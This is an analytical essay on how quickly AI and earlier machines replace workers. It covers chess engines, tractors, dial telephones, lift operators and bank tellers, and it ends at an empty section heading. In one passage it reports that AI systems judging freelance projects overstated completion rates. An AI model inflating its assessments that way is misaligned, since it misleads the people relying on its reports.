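The experiment supports the idea that people learn less when AI does the work, but it measured what they had learned rather than how long they later took to debug a program. Even if debugging speed fell by the same 17%, the programmer in the example would still save 3.2 of the four hours. The saving would disappear only if speed fell by half, which is more likely for someone who has never worked on the program than for its main author.

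Machines may also learn from one task how to do another. Trammell argues that they could gain more from this than any single worker does, because they can do a wider range of tasks, so automating two jobs could raise output by more than twice as much as automating one. *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, also models data from one task improving machines at others. In the model, this can produce complicated changes in the short run, but full automation of the economy is always slow in the long run. Machines could still take over a single job quickly.

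### The rising cost of accuracy

Chains and learning both give firms a reason to automate the last tasks in a group once they have automated the rest. The cost of accuracy, which Li and colleagues studied for computer vision, gives firms a reason to stop earlier. The labour a firm saves rises roughly in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes, but each increase in training data, training time or model size removes less uncertainty than the one before.

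Li and colleagues estimated these costs by training image classifiers of various sizes and calculating how much of a person's work on the visual part of a task each would save. The larger setup in the table used four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large.

| Possible answers per image | Labour saved, small setup | Labour saved, larger setup |
|---|---|---|
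| 2, such as "defective" or "sound" | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 500, such as animal species | 35.1% | 75.1% |

With the larger setup, increasing all three inputs by a further 10% would raise the labour saved by only about 0.4% in relative terms when there are two possible answers, and by about 1.6% when there are 500. Such estimates are the basis for the figure that 11% of vision-task wages are worth automating at single firms. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?* that the share of all American pay worth automating with computer vision is below 4%. Krass also quotes Martin Fleming, one of Li's co-authors, who calls partial automation "pervasive" and full automation limited to relatively few tasks.

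These percentages don't carry over to general-purpose agents. The largest classifier had 87.8 million parameters, and Li and colleagues left much larger models out of their comparison because those would "trivially achieve full automation" of tasks of reasonable complexity. Customers of a general-purpose agent also share its development cost. Some of the automation is partial because of the technology chosen. A camera can detect that a lorry's oil is low but can't detect the sound of an engine fault, so the driver still has to listen for it, however accurate the camera becomes. An agent that also processes sound might do that part of the inspection too.

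Diminishing returns probably do apply to automation, but they don't make partial automation permanent. Suppose ten people classify documents for a total of $1 million a year, with an error rate of 1% that the firm accepts. An AI with an error rate of e costs K/e a year, so halving its error rate doubles its cost. People correct its mistakes until only 1% of documents are wrong, at a cost of $1 million × (e − 0.01). The firm's total cost is lowest when the AI's error rate is √(K / $1 million). As the technology gets cheaper, K falls, and so does this error rate.

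| K | Best error rate for the AI | Yearly cost of the AI | Human work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | $100,000 | 0.9 posts |
| $2,500 | 5% | $50,000 | 0.4 posts |
| $400 | 2% | $20,000 | 0.1 posts |
| $100 | 1% | $10,000 | none |

Greater accuracy is disproportionately expensive in every row, and the firm prefers partial automation in all but the last. Yet nine of the ten posts are already gone in the first row, and the remaining human work disappears once the AI matches the error rate the firm accepted from people. Li and colleagues use the same standard, having asked workers how often people make mistakes in each task and required the AI to do no worse. Their claim that partial automation is often optimal in the long run therefore depends on human accuracy remaining expensive to reach, and their estimates hold the prices of computing and data fixed.

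Their calculation also leaves out the cost of interrupting the AI. A person who settles the uncertain cases partway through a workflow breaks the chain, so the firm pays for another handover and perhaps another check. In the three-step example, avoiding that interruption was worth accepting an AI that failed three times in four.

Agents can also become more accurate without more training by retrying and checking their own work. If each check catches 90% of the remaining mistakes, two checks cut an error rate of 5% to 0.05%, and the cost rises only in proportion to the number of checks. This works as long as the checks don't share the original attempt's blind spots. The AI systems that judged freelance projects overstated completion rates, which shows how badly that condition can fail. Near-perfect accuracy is therefore likely to become cheap first in work such as programming, where a test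 can expose a mistake that the AI would miss. It will probably stay expensive longest in work where finding a mistake takes a person as long as redoing the work.

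## Does steady progress produce a sudden switch?

The best-known argument that steady progress can end a role abruptly comes from Andy Jones, in *Horses* (2025). Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic and gave the piece as a five-minute talk. It covers the replacement of horses by engines, the defeat of chess players by computers, and a part of Jones's own job that Claude took over in six months. In each case, Jones says, the machine improved steadily but overtook its rival suddenly. The argument needs five premises, most of which Jones leaves unstated:

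1. Machines improve at a steady rate.
2. A person keeps a role only while the machine can't offer better quality for the price.
3. Human performers lie in a narrow band of ability, so an improving machine soon passes all of them.
4. Once it has passed them, a person working with the machine adds nothing.
5. Buyers then switch quickly.

A steady rate can produce a switch of almost any length. Suppose a machine costs $100 per job, and firms would adopt it at prices between $50 and $5 because their wages and workloads differ. The time between the first firm's switch and the last is

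years = log(50/5) / log(factor by which the cost falls each year).

| Rate of progress | Time between the first and last switch |
|---|---|
| 20% more performance for the money each decade | 126 years |
| Cost halves every two years | 6.6 years |
| Cost falls 13-fold a year | 11 months |

Jones gives 20% a decade as the rate for engines. The 13-fold fall is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score. If both figures are right, AI can move through a range of buyers in under a year, while engines would have needed a century to move through the same range.

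### Horses and tractors

Jones says 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The agricultural census figures in USDA's *Horses and Mules* show a 60% fall.

| Census year | Horses and mules on farms | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 6.3 million (25%) |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 5.0 million (26%) |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 6.3 million (45%) |
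| 1959 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million (61%) |

The number of horses and mules on farms took 39 years, from 1920 to 1959, to fall by almost 90%. Farms lost around half a million animals a year throughout, so the percentage declines grew mainly because fewer animals were left. Jones's figure of 25 million horses in 1920 also seems to include mules. Farms had 19.8 million horses that year according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*, and Time magazine put the total for the whole country at 21.5 million. Leaving out the mules doesn't bring the fall between 1930 and 1950 up to 90%, because the number of horses alone also fell by 60%.

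The national total combines regions that switched at different times. Between 1930 and 1950, the number of horses and mules fell by 72% in the plains and prairie states from Minnesota to Kansas, but by only 26% in the Southeast, where it then fell by 62% in under ten years. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) explains that labour in the Southeast was cheap and that many farmers grew small plots of cotton or tobacco. They couldn't afford a tractor and its equipment unless they also did paid work for their neighbours.

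Tractors took over the work faster than the number of horses and mules fell. Csorba's figures imply that horses pulled the mowers on about 74% of the acres mown in 1941, and on 5% or less in 1956. The number of horses and mules fell by 72% over the same 15 years. The mowing shares are rough, because Csorba assumed that farms with tractors used them for all their mowing. But many of the remaining animals had little to do. In 1956, about 15% of them did no farm work or only carried riders, and two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

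Farmers' breeding decisions changed earlier still. Between 1920 and 1925 the number of colts under two years old fell by 57%, and the total number of horses by 17%. The number of colts then stayed at about 1.1 million until 1935. Anyone counting only adult horses in 1925 would have missed how far farmers had already turned away from them. Time reported that the Department of Agriculture responded to the decline by advising farmers to breed more mares.

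The switch from horses is also only loosely linked to steady progress in engines. At 20% a decade, engines improved by 44% between 1930 and 1950, which hardly explains why farmers gave up horses then rather than earlier. They were buying tractors, which needed more than a good engine. Csorba attributes some of the savings to versatile models with interchangeable equipment, and cites a wartime study in the South in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to 50%. According to Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news service, the number of tractors on farms grew from 246,000 in 1920 to 4.7 million in 1954, a fast but not sudden rise of about 9% a year.

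### How long computers took to overtake chess players

Jones says that chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it makes this claim easy to check. A player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

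A player's expected score is 90% when 382 points ahead and 10% when 382 points behind. Moving between the two takes a 763-point change, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate would have lowered the grandmaster's expected score from 90% to 34%.

The dates are also wrong. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* charts the top programs on a Swedish rating list. The best program's rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to about 3570 in 2020, an average of 54 points a year. By that list, a grandmaster rated 2600 could expect to score 90% against the best program in about 1993, 49% in 2000 and 10% in about 2008. Matches between people and computers show a similarly gradual change.

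| Year | Event | Share of points won by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Harvard Cup | 84% |
| 1995 | Harvard Cup | 65% |
| 2000 | Nine grandmasters against Deep Junior in Dortmund | 50% |
| 2004 | Three grandmasters against three programs in Bilbao | 29% |
| 2005 | Michael Adams against Hydra | 8% |

The events had different rules and machines, so the table shows only the general trend. Still, over about 15 years, people went from winning most of the points to winning few of them.

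How narrow the human range is depends on whom it includes. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 points and the highest human rating ever at 2882. Computers took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to cross that range, although AI Impacts warns that its sources for the early ratings are poor. Professional players start at around 2200, and a program gaining 54 points a year would go from there to 2882 in under 13 years. An employer who hires only professionals would therefore see a much faster change than someone who followed computer chess from the start.

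An individual's experience can be more abrupt than either figure suggests. In 1984, a club player rated 1500 would already have expected to lose about two-thirds of the points to the best home computer, while the world champion stayed ahead of computers for another decade or more.

### When human help stopped improving chess programs

People still contributed to computer chess after the best programs could beat them. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could use any program but chose the moves themselves. An amateur team with ordinary computers won the first major one, held in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs.

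Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* examined what humans still contributed by comparing 850 performances by freestyle entrants (people playing with the help of programs) with about as many by unaided programs, all from 2005 to 2008. It used a later, stronger program to rate the moves. Freestyle entrants accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the unaided programs, probably because they made some larger mistakes.

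Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, gave people more time to contribute. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning games as late as 2017 with ideas that programs of the time had missed. In one game, a published guide recommended castling, and programs rated it highly because it kept an extra pawn. Castling led to a drawn endgame, but Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame.

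Edwards won the world correspondence chess championship that began in 2020, with only two more wins than losses. One of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. By then chess programs had adopted neural networks, and some strong tournaments ended without a win. An anonymous player in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the world final that began in 2022.

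People may still be adding something during a run of draws. Stronger players make fewer mistakes and so draw more often, as The Spectator notes. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person could improve some moves without changing any results. Chess then has a limit on quality, like the invoice that can't be improved once it is correct. The person's help is worth nothing to anyone who pays for results, whether or not it improves the moves.

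Chess programs therefore passed the best human players around 2006, but for at least another decade some people could still improve a program's play by working with it. Jones's argument leaves out this period.

### People and AI on other tasks

Other evidence is less favourable to mixed teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions, such as spotting a fake review, than on tasks that involved creating something.

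Two trials with physicians show how this can happen. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians used it.

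In a follow-up published in 2025, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, roughly to the level of GPT-4 alone. The estimate of the difference between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone was imprecise, so the physicians may have raised or lowered the score by several points. Both trials used written cases in which somebody had already examined the patient and chosen what to record, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

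A simple calculation shows why a person's help can turn into a hindrance. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, d the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly changes. The person's effect on the success rate is

(1 − p) × d − p × f.

Suppose the person corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct answers.

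| AI alone | AI with the person | Person's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | +6 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 points |
| 95% | 92.8% | −2.2 points |
| 99% | 94.6% | −4.4 points |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but as the AI improves, they have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time, the firm gets better results without the person. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person is useful only if they spoil no more than about one in 200 of its correct answers.

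This may be why people remained useful for longer in correspondence chess than the physicians' results would suggest. A player with several days for a move can test an unusual idea on the computer before playing it, and so rarely replaces a good move with a bad one, whereas a physician with a few minutes per case has to rely on judgement. Giving people more time or better ways to check their corrections could keep them useful for longer, but would make each case more expensive.

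### The falling price of AI

Even an AI that is no better than a person can be chosen because it costs less. Epoch AI illustrates the average 13-fold yearly fall in cost with a test of PhD-level science questions, on which the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If the cost of doing a job fell at the average rate, an AI that cost ten times as much as a person would cost the same after 11 months and a tenth as much after another 11.

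The IBM supercomputer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone played at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000. Much of the reduction came from better software. *A closer look at chess scalings* estimates that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1997, whereas the programs of the day needed the home computers of about 2006.

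Savings from software can reach buyers much faster than tractors reached farms, because nobody has to build and deliver a new machine for each customer. Wide use of AI still needs data centres, which take time to build, but an improved model can run in existing ones.

Epoch's figure is still a poor guide to the cost of replacing a person. It tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, but a buyer who needs better work than last year's AI could do has to pay for a newer model. It also counts only the cost of running the AI. Suppose an AI report costs $10 to generate and $20 for a person to check. A 13-fold fall in the AI's price cuts the total from $30 to $20.77, and making the AI free would save only another 77 cents. Once checking is the main expense, replacing the person depends on the AI becoming reliable enough to go unchecked, which a lower price alone doesn't ensure.

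### Why buyers may not switch at once

Jones's own job shows how quickly a switch can happen when there are few obstacles. In 2024, Jones and other experienced employees at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. In December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

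New employees could start asking Claude without anyone's permission, a bad answer probably wasted a few minutes, and they could still ask a colleague. People had been answering only 4,000 questions, so most of Claude's answers can't have replaced human ones. Staff asked far more questions once asking was easy. Jones also lost a task rather than a role, as is clear from the talk.

Other buyers have reasons to wait. A hospital that removes a physician from a decision may become liable for the AI's mistakes, and the law may require a physician's signature anyway. Some customers simply prefer a person. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, finds chess encouraging because it has become more popular since computers surpassed people. Spectators want to watch two people compete, so a better program doesn't replace the players. That preference doesn't protect the analyst who used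 to find new moves for a grandmaster.

Firms also need time to reorganise. Southeast AgNet describes how farmers who bought tractors had to learn to maintain and repair engines. Many small farms had to merge with others before a tractor was worth buying. Telephone companies took decades to replace their operators after automatic exchanges became available. If some firms need one year to rearrange their work around AI and others ten, they will switch at different times over a nine-year period, even if AI becomes good enough for all of them on the same day.

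Of these obstacles, differences between firms spread a switch out, as differences between farms did with tractors. But an obstacle that all firms share can make the switch sudden, because they may all adopt AI when it disappears. Suppose the firms in the first example would adopt AI within 11 months of each other, but a law requires a person to do the work for the next five years. By the time the law changes, the AI is cheap enough for all of them, so its use could jump in a year when the AI itself hardly improved.

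A shared legal requirement therefore delays the switch but makes it harder to see in usage data. Meanwhile, firms can test the AI alongside their staff and prepare to operate without those staff, which would make the switch even faster once it begins.

### Jumps in ability and jumps in use

Jones calls the sudden part "equivalence to humans", which covers both a jump in ability, when a machine goes from failing at a job to doing it as well as a person, and a jump in use, when buyers stop paying people to do it. Chess programs made no great jump in ability, since they took about 15 years to go from losing most games against grandmasters to winning most of them. The number of colts fell by more than half in five years without any comparable improvement in engines. Jones's colleagues changed their habits in six months, after Claude had crossed a threshold that may have been quite low.

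Steady improvement can explain either kind of jump, but only under conditions that vary from one kind of work to another.

| Kind of work | Is the range to cross narrow? | Does human help become worthless? | Do buyers switch quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering colleagues' routine questions | Yes | Yes, for most questions | Yes, within months |
| Pulling farm machinery | No, because farms differed widely | Nearly, except for light work | Within about 15 years for mowing |
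| Analysing chess moves | Among professionals, about 13 years' progress | Yes, but a decade or more after computers took the lead | Probably, since programs are cheap |
| Playing chess for an audience | Yes, among professionals | The human contest is the product | No |
| Diagnosing patients | Unclear outside written cases | Sometimes, in written cases | No, because of liability and the law |

The argument is strongest for work that people deliver as text, that any buyer can order from the same AI service, and in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to notice. For such work, a price that falls 13-fold a year can go from low enough for a few buyers to low enough for all of them before most have reviewed their staffing once. The argument is weaker where a person must be present, where customers want a human, or where each employer must first reorganize its work.

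Most roles contain several of these kinds of work. Jones could lose the task of answering new staff's questions in six months and keep the rest of the job, because the other tasks had different thresholds. A whole role ends suddenly only if its remaining tasks pass their thresholds at about the same time, or if one last task has been preventing the others from being automated. The steady-progress argument gives no reason to expect either. That reason has to come from the models of jobs in which tasks depend on each other.

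## Four past occupations: weavers, telephone operators, lift operators and bank tellers

Weavers, telephone operators, lift operators and bank tellers all lost tasks to machines long before modern AI, with very different results. Each of three indicators available at the time would have led to a badly wrong forecast for at least one of these occupations: the share of the work that machines did, output per worker, and whether any machine could do the whole job.

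### Weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In Britain, machines took over spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. People still wove all the yarn by hand, mostly at home, so cheap yarn brought hand-loom weavers a boom from about 1780 to 1800. Then factories began to install power looms.

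| Date | Power looms in Britain | Hand-loom weavers | A hand-loom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | almost none | 184,000 | 240 pence |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 99 pence |
| Early 1830s | at least 100,000 | about 250,000 | 75 pence |

Weavers' pay fell by 59% in 14 years, while their number grew. They had few other jobs to go to, because the cotton factories expanded too slowly to employ them all. Many responded by working longer hours.

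Power looms can't account for the whole fall in pay. In 1813 there were still 88 hand-loom weavers for every power loom, yet Acemoglu and Johnson's averages for the cotton industry imply that a hand-loom weaver earned only about 165 pence by 1815. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers attracted by the boom probably pushed pay down before the machines did.

Hand-loom weavers lost their work to people tending power looms, which only ever automated part of the job. By the mid-1820s, one boy with two power looms could make up to 15 times as much cloth as a hand-loom weaver. At that rate, the power looms of 1833 could have made three times as much as all the hand-loom weavers in Britain. Hand-loom weaving died out over roughly another generation.

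In 1819 the economist David Ricardo mistakenly told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. His claim fitted what had happened during the boom, when many displaced spinners had become weavers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book to say that he had changed his mind. According to MIT Stone Center (2026), weavers gained when yarn became cheaper and lost when machines took over weaving. Growiec's model of full automation has the same pattern, with spinning and weaving as the two complementary tasks.

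Weavers in American factories did much better. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, estimates that power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it. The job count leaves out the home weavers who lost their work to the factories.

Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, explains what was left for people to do. The first power looms raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, sent the shuttle across with the crosswise thread, pressed that thread into place and wound up the cloth. The weaver still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and free stuck shuttles. If these interruptions never overlap,

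looms per weaver = 60 / minutes of attention each loom needs per hour.

A weaver could tend about two of the first power looms, which implies up to 30 minutes of attention per loom each hour. By 1902 a weaver tended seven or eight, which implies about eight minutes per loom. Each loom also produced almost four times as much, so output per hour of weaving rose more than 25-fold over the century, a labour saving of about 96%. The 98% figure probably also covers jobs such as preparing the threads, which hand-loom weavers had done themselves.

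The time saved on a weaver's separate tasks added up, as in the consultancy that sold reports, because every minute saved on bobbins or broken threads let the weaver run more looms. But looms and weavers were poor substitutes for each other. In Bessen's simulations, the elasticity of substitution between them was about 0.1, so adding looms without adding weavers raised output very little.

Skill mattered for the same reason. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. The number of looms per weaver rose sevenfold, but Bessen calculates that the century's inventions explain only about a doubling. He attributes much of the rest to weavers' improved skill. Late in the century, weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' wages.

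Factory weaving continued to employ people for about a century, even though machines took over 96% or 98% of the labour. An observer relying on that figure, or on output per worker, would have wrongly predicted its end. Noticing that no machine could work without a weaver would have led to a better prediction for the factories, but not for the people weaving at home. Employment in American textiles eventually fell. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* attributes this to demand, because customers who already had enough cloth stopped buying more when prices fell.

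### Telephone operators

Early telephones had no dial. A caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator plugged a wire into a switchboard, timed the call and wrote a ticket for the bill. In large cities, two or three operators might handle one call.

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, opened its first dial exchange in 1919 and closed its last manual one in 1978. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records to count telephone operators.

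| Year | AT&T telephones with dial service | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other firms' switchboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | none | 73,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | almost none | 135,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 41,000 |

During the 1920s, almost a third of AT&T's telephones switched to dial, but telephone companies still employed 35% more operators by the end of the decade because people made many more calls. In the 1930s, the total number of operators, including those at other firms, fell by only about 5%.

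The makeup of the workforce changed much more than the total number of operators. Telephone companies mostly recruited white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. The number of operators in this group fell by about 61% during the 1930s, while the number of other operators at telephone companies rose by almost half. The Great Depression probably reduced recruitment, but comparisons between cities suggest that dial telephones did too. When a city switched to dialling, the number of young operators there immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The supply of newcomers fell long before the total number of operators did, as with colts on American farms.

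Operators over 25 suffered most. Ten years later, those whose city had switched were about seven percentage points less likely to have any job than similar operators elsewhere. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to find work as those who had entered before it, and many became secretaries or worked in restaurants.

Changing to dial cut the number of AT&T operators in a city by nearly half, even though the machines could not do everything an operator did. Customers took over part of the work by dialling, the switch made the connection, and other employees took over some of the remaining tasks. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

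### Why AT&T took so long

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, find that AT&T's first trials of mechanical switching, in the early 1900s, saved little money and did not improve service. Once the machines improved, the company still had to change almost everything connected to them, because it had designed its telephones, bills, directories and buildings around operators. For example, callers asked for an exchange by name and a four-digit number, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial before people could call another exchange themselves.

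Feigenbaum and Gross model a firm with several activities, such as billing and customer service, that all depend on one shared task, in this case switching. Automating a task saves money, but the firm also saves money when an activity and the shared task use the same kind of technology. The cost of one activity is

1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − β if both are manual or both are automated,

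where α is the saving from automating both tasks and β is the benefit of a match. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

| What the firm automates | Calculation | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Only switching | 1 − 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Switching and the activity's own task | 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.50 |

Automating only the switching raises the cost, because the firm loses more from the mismatch than it saves on labour. Automating both tasks cuts the cost by more than a third, but the firm has to buy all the machines and reorganise all the activities. It may therefore wait for years while the technology improves, then make all the changes at once. Of the three kinds of model, this is closest to chaining, in which the value of automating one step depends on how the firm does the neighbouring steps.

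Feigenbaum and Gross designed the model with AT&T in mind, so its fit to AT&T is weak evidence for it. Changes in the rest of the workforce are better evidence. After a city switched, telephone companies there employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers and fewer electricians, as one would expect if they had reorganised far more than the switchboard. AT&T's monopoly is unlikely to explain the delay, because the switch also took decades where the state ran the telephones, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

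Manual switching also became disproportionately expensive as local networks grew, because a network with N subscribers has N × (N − 1)/2 possible connections. A city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion. Dial service therefore saved the most money in the largest cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

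AT&T's engineers predicted in 1917 that mechanical switching would reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%. This was somewhat high but useful as a forecast for a single city, but applied to the whole country it would have missed the growth of the 1920s. Output per worker was almost useless as a warning sign, since calls grew about sixfold between 1902 and 1937 and employment in the industry grew about fivefold. The existence of a working machine would have been the most misleading sign. The machine was 30 years old when AT&T first used it, and although a speaker at a congressional hearing in 1940 expected complete mechanisation within a few years, it took another 38 years.

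### Lift operators

A lift operator rode in the car, started it, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* dates the automatic lift to 1900 and reports that Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one. According to GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today*, most new lifts in 1950 weren't automatic, but by 1959 nearly all were. Both are popular accounts, so their dates may be only approximate.

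Partial automation saved almost no labour in lift operation. Suppose a building has ten lifts with an operator in each, and better controls take over 80% of the operators' work. The building still needs ten operators, because each can work in only one lift at a time. Once the controls take over the remaining 20%, it needs none. Weavers, by contrast, could tend more looms when each loom needed less attention.

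| Share of the operator's tasks automated | Operators needed for ten lifts | Operators needed if they could share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A model that adds up tasks gives the last column, which is wrong for lifts until the very end. The multiplying model is closer, because a lift that travels perfectly but can't open its doors is useless. However, the focus effect gave operators little protection, because extra time can improve little once a lift stops level with the floor and the doors open.

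By 1950 the last obstacle to lifts without operators was largely passengers' distrust. An operator reassured them, even when the machine could do everything else. Strikes gave landlords a reason to overcome this distrust. In September 1945, lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike, and people who worked in tall buildings had to climb the stairs or stay at home. In the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, the risk of a strike is part of the cost of employing people. But if most new lifts still had operators five years later, the strike alone can't have been enough to make landlords switch.

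A building code or union contract could also require an operator in a lift that didn't need one. The operator's role then resembled that of the professional who only signs off on work.

Buyers of new lifts seem to have switched to automatic models within about ten years, but operators' jobs probably took longer to disappear. If building owners replaced their lifts every 25 years on average, and every new lift was automatic, about 4% of the original jobs would have disappeared each year. An observer in 1955 would have learned more about the future of the job from manufacturers' orders than from the number of operators.

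Ten years earlier, none of the usual measures would have helped predict when lift operators would be replaced. The share of tasks that machines could do and the existence of a complete substitute would both have suggested that the job would end around 1900. Output per operator hardly changed, except when lifts got faster, because each car needed one operator until it could run without one.

### Bank tellers

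The first American cash machine opened in 1969. There were about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The machines took over some of tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. An essay by David Oks, excerpted in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents for a machine and $1.07 for a teller. Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

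Bessen's first reason is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. His second reason is that tellers spent more of their time on work the machines couldn't do, such as advising small businesses and selling financial products. This is the focus effect again, and it made each remaining teller more valuable to the bank.

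The growth in branches did not fully offset the fall in tellers per branch. Going from 20 tellers per branch to 13 is a 35% cut, so banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. With 43% more, the number of tellers in urban branches would have fallen by about 7%. Bessen's figures therefore explain why cash machines did little damage to teller employment, but not why the number of tellers doubled. Some of that growth must have had other causes, such as the general expansion of banking, and it might have been faster without cash machines.

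Then the number of tellers began to fall. Oks (2026) attributes the decline to the smartphone. Cash machines took over a few tasks while banking still relied on branches, but mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch at all. The tellers' remaining tasks lost value even though no machine had taken them over.

A gradual fall in visits can lead a bank to close a branch abruptly. Suppose a branch costs $1 million a year to run and earns the bank an average of $20 per visit.

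| Visits a year | Income from the branch | Profit or loss | Tellers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | $1.2 million | $200,000 profit | 13 |
| 55,000 | $1.1 million | $100,000 profit | 13 |
| 45,000 | $0.9 million | $100,000 loss | 0, if the bank closes the branch |

When the branch closes, three-quarters of the original visitors still want to come, and some want a person's advice, but all 13 tellers lose their jobs. In practice a bank would first cut staff, which would delay the closure, but it can't go below the few people needed to keep a branch open.

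Oks' explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, and bank mergers and card payments also made branches less necessary. Separating these causes would require a comparison like the one between cities with and without dial telephones.

An observer who counted the tasks that cash machines could do would have predicted a decline in teller jobs about 40 years too early. In June 2011, when the number of tellers was near its peak, Barack Obama still cited cash machines as an example of technology displacing workers. Someone who relied on the absence of a complete substitute would have expected the job to last and would not have foreseen the later decline. Someone who tracked output per worker would have expected losses from the late 1980s, as each branch needed fewer tellers.

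The cash machine period fits the adding model. Banks opened more branches, which made up for most of the labour saved in each one, and the focus effect also helped. None of the three models covers the smartphone period, because they all assume that customers still want the product that the tasks produce.

### One workplace and the whole country

The switch from manual to dial telephony was sudden for the workers in any one exchange but slow across the country. An exchange needed two to three years of preparation, then switched in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

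| Occupation | At one workplace | Across the country |
|---|---|---|
| British hand-loom weavers | Pay fell year after year | Pay more than halved in 14 years, and numbers held up into the 1830s |
| American telephone operators | Minutes, after years of preparation | Almost 59 years from the first AT&T dial exchange to the last manual one |
| American lift operators | As soon as the owner changed the controls | About ten years for new lifts, longer for old ones |
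| American bank tellers | The day the branch closed | About 40 years of growth, then a decline |

If AT&T's exchanges had all been the same size and had been automated at an even rate over 59 years, 1.7% of the original operators' posts would have disappeared each year. At first, growth of 2% a year in calls would have fully offset that loss. National employment figures are therefore a poor warning for an individual worker, who needs to know when their own employer will automate.

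### Why famous cases are a biased sample

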